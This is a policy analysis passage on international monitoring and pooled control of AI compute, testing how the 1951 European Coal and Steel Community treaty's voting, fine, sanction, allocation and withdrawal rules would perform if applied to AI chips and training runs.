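A second war began in February 2026. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran then provided for IAEA supervision. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*). In October he was still asking for access at the Security Council (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). Inspectors visited only one Iranian site in the latest quarter, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

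Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also worries that the agency's information might leak. Iran may have other motives, but plans that combine inspection of data centres with the threat of missile strikes could face the same problem, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors from learning where its chips are.

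Compute inspectors could at least partly avoid Iraq's problem if a treaty let them visit undeclared sites from the start. North Korea's problem would be harder to avoid because the agency's members would have much less time to respond. A developer with one of the largest data centres might finish a forbidden training run before the members had agreed to meet.

### National power behind the inspectors

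A government can act quickly when the company is in its own country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In 1959, by contrast, the High Authority waited 26 days for ministers to vote on its coal plan, which they rejected.

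The Commerce Department could act without other governments' votes or a new treaty because Anthropic is an American company and has to obey American law. Anthropic could cut off access to the models because customers used them through its service rather than on their own machines. An international agency that found the same problem would have had to persuade Washington to act.

An executive order the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

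Other countries therefore had no vote on the withdrawal and no reliable way to find out what tests the models had to pass before they returned. They would also have had no vote if Washington had approved a model they considered dangerous. A monitoring agency could give its members the test results, but Washington would still make the decision.

The effect of the agency's findings would depend on who had broken the rules. Exporting countries could cut off supplies to a small state. They already restrict exports to China, so they would have less left to threaten it with. If the agency found that an American company had broken the rules, only the American government could easily stop the company. The nuclear system is similarly unequal, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

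*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead. This approach looks less promising now that China's best downloadable model is only about three months behind the frontier. Relying on American power alone would also leave the rest of the world dependent on one government's judgement.

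### Monitoring or pooled control?

| | Monitoring only | Pooled control |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of joining | Easier, because governments keep their powers | Harder, because governments give up some decisions |
| Speed | Basic checks could start soon, but the response depends on governments | Slower to set up, but quick to act if the executive can decide alone |
| Intrusion | Declarations, inspections and some computing records | The same, plus limits on what owners may run |
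| Stopping a breach | Only if a government acts | The common body can refuse permission or order a stop |
| Effect on racing | Can calm false fears or confirm real ones | Can hold everyone back, if all the leading developers are included |
| Risk of abuse | Leaks of secrets and biased reports | The same, plus unfair refusals of compute |

Monitoring's biggest advantage is that rivals might accept it. The IAEA's members include 178 of the 193 UN member states, while the Community began with six. Agreements are sometimes possible even when a country refuses inspectors. Belfield notes that the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national intelligence. Satellites could help to find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips are computing, so rules on training would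 need more cooperation than limits on missile launchers did.

Better information might also slow a race, though it does not always. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite pictures in 1961 showed that it had very few, but the United States went on building missiles. If an agency reported that a rival had twice as many chips as expected, the agency's members would probably want more chips themselves.

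A body that can only inspect is also less dangerous than one that can refuse compute. Ansari warns that central control could help large AI companies suppress competitors, or oppressive governments suppress research. Monitoring has risks too. Inspectors might leak trade secrets, which is why the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring tool for enforcement.

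The best argument for pooled control is that it allows earlier action than monitoring does. Inspectors usually find a breach after it has begun, and their governments then have to agree on a response. If developers need a common body's permission before a large run, the body can refuse it. It can also refuse a company from a friendly country, whereas governments often hesitate to punish an ally. The company could still disobey, so the body would need national officials or a working off-switch to stop it.

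Jointly run computing may also be easier to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because members of a joint institution normally see how it uses what they contribute. They give the European Coal and Steel Community as an example, although its members never combined their mines and mills. States could see what happened inside a shared data centre, but they would still need inspectors and intelligence to find out whether one of them was secretly running another.

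Many people see monitoring as a necessary first stage, whichever system comes later. Nobody can set a quota without knowing how many chips exist, and the steel quotas of the 1980s depended on production figures the Commission could check. Ansari recommends starting now with chip registries and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers, while engineers work on tools that are harder to build. This is sensible because neither measure would commit a government to pooled control.

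But governments that start with monitoring may never move on to stronger controls. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, a plan much closer to pooled control than to inspection. The Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA opened in 1957 with much weaker powers, and almost seventy years later it still cannot punish a state that shuts it out. If governments want monitoring of AI to lead to something stronger, they could agree at the start on the consequences of each kind of breach, as members of the Secure Chips Agreement would do for chip sales.

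## How would the treaty's rules perform if applied to compute?

Governments that want to agree in advance on the consequences of a breach could start from the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*. Its voting rules, maximum fines and deadlines are precise enough to apply to compute. The results below are illustrations that combine the 1951 rules with recent figures and some invented ones, without considering whether any government would sign.

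The rules work very differently depending on who joins, so this section tests them on two groups, each with six members, as the Community had. The global group is the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union, which votes as one member. The middle-power group is France, Germany, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

### Votes in the global group

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The European Union has about 5 per cent. On any of these figures, only the United States passes the 20 per cent test in Article 28.

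| In favour | Against | Result (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, EU, Japan, Taiwan | China, South Korea | Passes |
| China, EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | United States | Fails, because no large producer is in favour |
| United States, China, EU | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Fails, because the tie-break needs two large producers |

The United States could block any ordinary proposal alone, which neither France nor West Germany could do. It would still need the support of three other members to pass one. A proposal that split the members three to three would always fail, even if the United States and China both supported it.

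The United States could also end a limit it had accepted. Under the treaty, production quotas lapsed at any government's request unless a majority of the Council that included at least one large producer voted to keep them. The United States could therefore agree to a ceiling on training and end it a month later, even if every other government voted to keep it.

But some decisions needed a two-thirds majority with no condition about size, so any four members could outvote the United States on them. These included raising the levy above 1 per cent, the most the authority could charge without a vote. A 1 per cent levy on the AI industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year, would raise almost $10 billion. Four members could then double the rate, although American companies would pay most of the levy.

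### What counts as production?

A ton of coal came from one mine in one country, so the Community could easily tell who had produced it. An AI chip may be designed by an American company, manufactured by a Taiwanese one, fitted with Korean memory and used in a data centre in a fourth country.

If "production" meant making chips, Taiwan would probably hold the veto. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). South Korea sends a growing share of its chip exports to Taiwan, where TSMC combines Korean memory with processors (Wang, *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*, 2026). China would be very unlikely to accept a body in which Taiwan could veto its proposals.

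China's weight also depends on the unit of measurement. Using the ownership data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11.5 per cent of world compute by electrical power, but only around 5 per cent by performance. A Taiwanese news report, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), puts China's share at about 18 per cent by number of chips. By that measure, China would be close to becoming the second large producer, which would end the American veto and make the tie-break apply again.

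The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because information about China's systems is limited. If China declared 15 per cent of the members' compute, it would have to raise its own declared total by about 42 per cent to reach the 20 per cent line. This would give a government a reason to declare hidden data centres, but also to build new ones, which is a bad incentive in a body meant to restrain building.

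Counting compute by location or by owner would not settle who controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026) find in *AI supply chain country report* that Swiss-based companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. In Vietnam the pattern is reversed. They conclude that neither a company's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish government control.

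### Votes among middle powers

The middle powers own little compute today, but their plans suggest which of them might qualify as large producers. The table combines Europe 2031's forecast for French and German capacity in 2031 with the gigawatt-scale projects it lists for the other four countries. Companies may never build some of these projects.

| Member | Planned capacity | Share of the group (illustration) |
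|---|---|---|
| France | 7.8 GW | 31% |
| India | 5.0 GW | 20% |
| South Korea | 4.0 GW | 16% |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 15% |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 10% |
| Germany | 1.9 GW | 8% |

France and India would hold the positions France and West Germany held in 1951. Neither could block a proposal alone, and together they could pass one with a single ally. But India would qualify for its position by less than a percentage point. If it cancelled one of its 1 GW projects, its share would fall to 17 per cent and France would gain a veto. The same would happen if the United Arab Emirates joined with its planned 5 GW.

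A larger group could be unable to approve ordinary proposals. Suppose all the European countries in the forecast joined separately, along with India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. France would still be the largest member, but with only 17 per cent of the group's compute. No member would reach the 20 per cent threshold, so even a unanimous Council could not approve an ordinary proposal. The founders chose a threshold that suited six countries, two of them large, and it does not work if the membership changes much.

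A middle-power authority would also have to regulate many American companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, tracks more than 170 national AI projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. The treaty applied to any company that produced coal or steel on members' territory, wherever its owners lived. A compute authority with that rule could fine an American company for what it did in a French data centre, but the company could move its next training run to the United States.

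### A company that hides a training run

Suppose a developer with $50 billion a year in regulated sales secretly trains a model and gives the inspectors false figures. Under Article 47, the authority could fine it at most 1 per cent of those sales, or $500 million. It could add 5 per cent of average daily sales, about $6.8 million, for each day the company continued to withhold the correct figures.

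*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects the cost of each year's leading training run, and these penalties can be compared with that cost.

| Year | Projected cost of the leading run | Maximum fine as a share of that cost (illustration) | Days of delay before all penalties equal the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | 45% | 88 |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | 18% | 336 |
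| 2028 | $6.6 billion | 8% | 891 |

The fine would rise with the company's sales, but sales would have to grow sixfold in two years to keep up with these costs.

The possible gain matters more to the company than the fine. If the secret model raised sales by 5 per cent for one year, and the company kept a fifth of the extra revenue as profit, that profit would cover the whole $500 million fine. If the company expected inspectors to catch only half of such runs, a rise of 2.5 per cent would be enough to break even on average. A fine worth less than four days' sales would probably not deter a company that thought its future depended on the next model.

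The treaty's fines would deter a research company with few customers even less. They were based only on sales of regulated products, so a laboratory with $100 million in such sales would risk a fine of $1 million, plus about $13,700 a day. A company that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would have no sales from that model to count.

Hiding the run is a separate offence from exceeding a quota. Article 58 allowed a fine for exceeding a quota, up to the value of the irregular production. This limit worked for steel because every excess ton had a market price. A model's value could mean what it cost to train, what it has earned so far or what it may earn later. If value meant training cost, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $1.1 billion. If it meant sales to date, the maximum would be zero for a model that inspectors found before its release. It would also be zero for a model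 that the developer gave away, which might be the most dangerous case.

It is also hard to say which part of a model is irregular. If a company was allowed 10²⁶ FLOP and used 35 per cent more, about 26 per cent of the run was illegal, which is roughly $285 million of a run that cost $1.1 billion. But the model itself can't be divided this way, because the extra training may have produced the ability that the limit was supposed to prevent. An authority could avoid this argument by setting the fine at several times the cost of the entire run, to allow for the runs it never finds.

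### A government that breaks the rules

Under Article 88, a member government that conducted a forbidden training run in a military data centre would have two months to appeal against a finding that it had broken the treaty, and another two months to appeal against any sanctions. The article set no time limit for the hearing, the judgment or the ministers' vote.

Some of the Community's other disputes give rough timings. The Court annulled the Monnet rebate about 11 months after the rebate began, and took almost 23 months to decide on the refusal of a single sales agency for the Ruhr. The ministers voted on the coal plan 26 days after receiving it. None of these cases involved sanctions, and sanctions against a government might well take longer.

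| Step | If the government does not appeal | If it appeals |
|---|---|---|
| The authority hears the government | 1 month (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) |
| Time to comply or appeal | 1 month (assumed) | 2 months |
| The Court decides | None | 11 to 23 months |
| The Council votes | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total (illustration) | 3 months | 15 to 27 months |

A run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten days on the largest known data centre. The offender could complete nine such runs before the quickest possible vote, and at least 45 if it appealed. It could also add much more hardware in that time. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports 2.5-fold yearly growth. At that rate, quarterly chip sales would provide three times as much computing power after 15 months and almost eight times as much after 27.

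Under Article 39, the Court could order provisional measures while it considered a case. If the rule applied to compute, the judges might order a government to pause its training run. But they could do this only if someone had brought a case, and they had no officers to enforce the order inside a military data centre.

In the global group, four of the six members would have to approve sanctions, and the accused member could vote. The United States or China could therefore block sanctions against itself with the support of two other members. Given present alliances, the United States would find that support much more easily.

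The sanctions themselves might hurt an offender. The treaty let the High Authority authorise members to suspend the common market's rules against it, which for compute could mean refusing to supply chips. South Korea and Taiwan could together hold up most new American AI chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, so this would be a serious threat at the moment. But refusing supply would not stop a training run on chips the offender already had.

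### Who would get scarce chips?

Article 59 was meant for shortages like this. If the ministers deadlocked, the High Authority had to divide the supply according to each country's consumption and exports, regardless of where the goods came from. Suppose the global group's authority had a million new chips of equal performance to divide.

| What the authority counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
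|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are made | Almost none | Few | Almost all, to Taiwan |
| Where compute has gone since 2022 | 720,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Where the users are, if half of American processing serves other countries outside China | 360,000 | 100,000 | 540,000 |

The treaty ruled out the method in the first row. The second row's method comes closest to what it required. A French steelworks consumed the coal it burned, even if it sold the steel in Italy. Similarly, a data centre in Virginia consumes its chips even if its customers live in Berlin.

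On that reading, Article 59 would change very little. 何's report puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. An allocation based on the whole period since 2022 would reduce this to 72 per cent, so American companies would lose 60,000 chips in every million. Countries with few data centres would still receive few chips, because they had received few before.

The authority would redistribute far more if it shared out processing instead of chips and counted the users' countries as the consumers. In the third row, which uses an invented figure for foreign customers, the United States would lose more than half of the new chips it now gets. Article 59 would give it no veto, so its negotiators would spend a lot of time on the definition of "consumption".

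The authority would also divide the AI industry's share of compute among companies. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Officials who set allocations would then, in effect, decide who could train a frontier model. If they based allocations on past consumption, they would protect the current leaders from newcomers.

The treaty's fines would work better for chips than for models, because chips have prices. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would be worth roughly $312 million. A company that diverted that many from their assigned use would face a fine of up to twice their value, or about $625 million.

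The middle-power group would have few chips of its own to allocate under Article 59. South Korea makes memory, but the group would depend on outsiders for nearly all its finished AI chips, so it could divide only what the United States and Taiwan chose to sell to its members.

### What would have to change?

A compute authority would most urgently need the power to stop a training run before an appeal is heard. The treaty's merger rules offer a model. Under Article 66, the High Authority could take precautionary measures at any time, and an appeal did not suspend them unless the Court ordered it. A compute authority could order a pause at once and let a judge hear the company within days. To enforce a pause against a government, it would need something like the shared off-switches in the IOCCR plan.

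The Community had to compensate companies for harm caused by its own faults. A compute authority's mistakes would be expensive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that the leading computing cluster of 2026 will cost $5.7 billion. Over an assumed working life of four years, that is $3.9 million a day, so a mistaken thirty-day pause would waste about $117 million of hardware time, not counting lost sales. An authority that had to pay compensation might hesitate when it should act, but one that did not could halt a company on weak evidence or to please a competitor's government.

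The voting rule would have to change too, but no weighting by compute can satisfy everyone while one country has 75 per cent. If a proposal needed the support of members with more than a quarter of the compute, the United States could veto it. If it needed a quarter or less, the others could bind the United States against its will. Lowering the large-producer threshold from 20 to 10 per cent would come closest to the balance of 1951, provided China's share stayed above 10 per cent. Either power could then outvote the other with three allies, and the two together would need only one ally. But China and three allies could then impose limits on most of the world's AI industry, and an American government that foresaw this would not join.

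A compute authority would also need some power over companies that build with their own money, and controlling the sale of new chips is the most practical way to get it. If the authority blocked chip sales to China, China could not quickly replace them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But whoever approved chip sales would have power over hospitals, banks and armies as well as AI developers, and could use that power in unrelated disputes.

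Tighter control would also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It found one likely route by comparing trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An authority could make such comparisons routinely, but only after the chips had arrived.

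Finally, the authority would need a rule on leaving. The 1951 treaty set out how a country could join and how members could amend the text, and it fixed a term of fifty years, but it had no article on withdrawal. A government that wanted to leave lawfully would have needed every other member to ratify an amendment. Few governments would accept that for compute, because nobody can predict what AI will be able to do in five years.

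An exit rule would have to prevent a member from using its notice period to prepare for a race. One solution is to stop all deliveries of new chips to a country from the day it gives notice. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the other countries could use all the new chips, the United States' share would fall from 75 per cent to 30 per cent within twelve months of giving notice. That would give a member a strong reason to stay, but also to stockpile chips before giving notice. The remaining members would also gain so much from a departure that they might try to provoke one.
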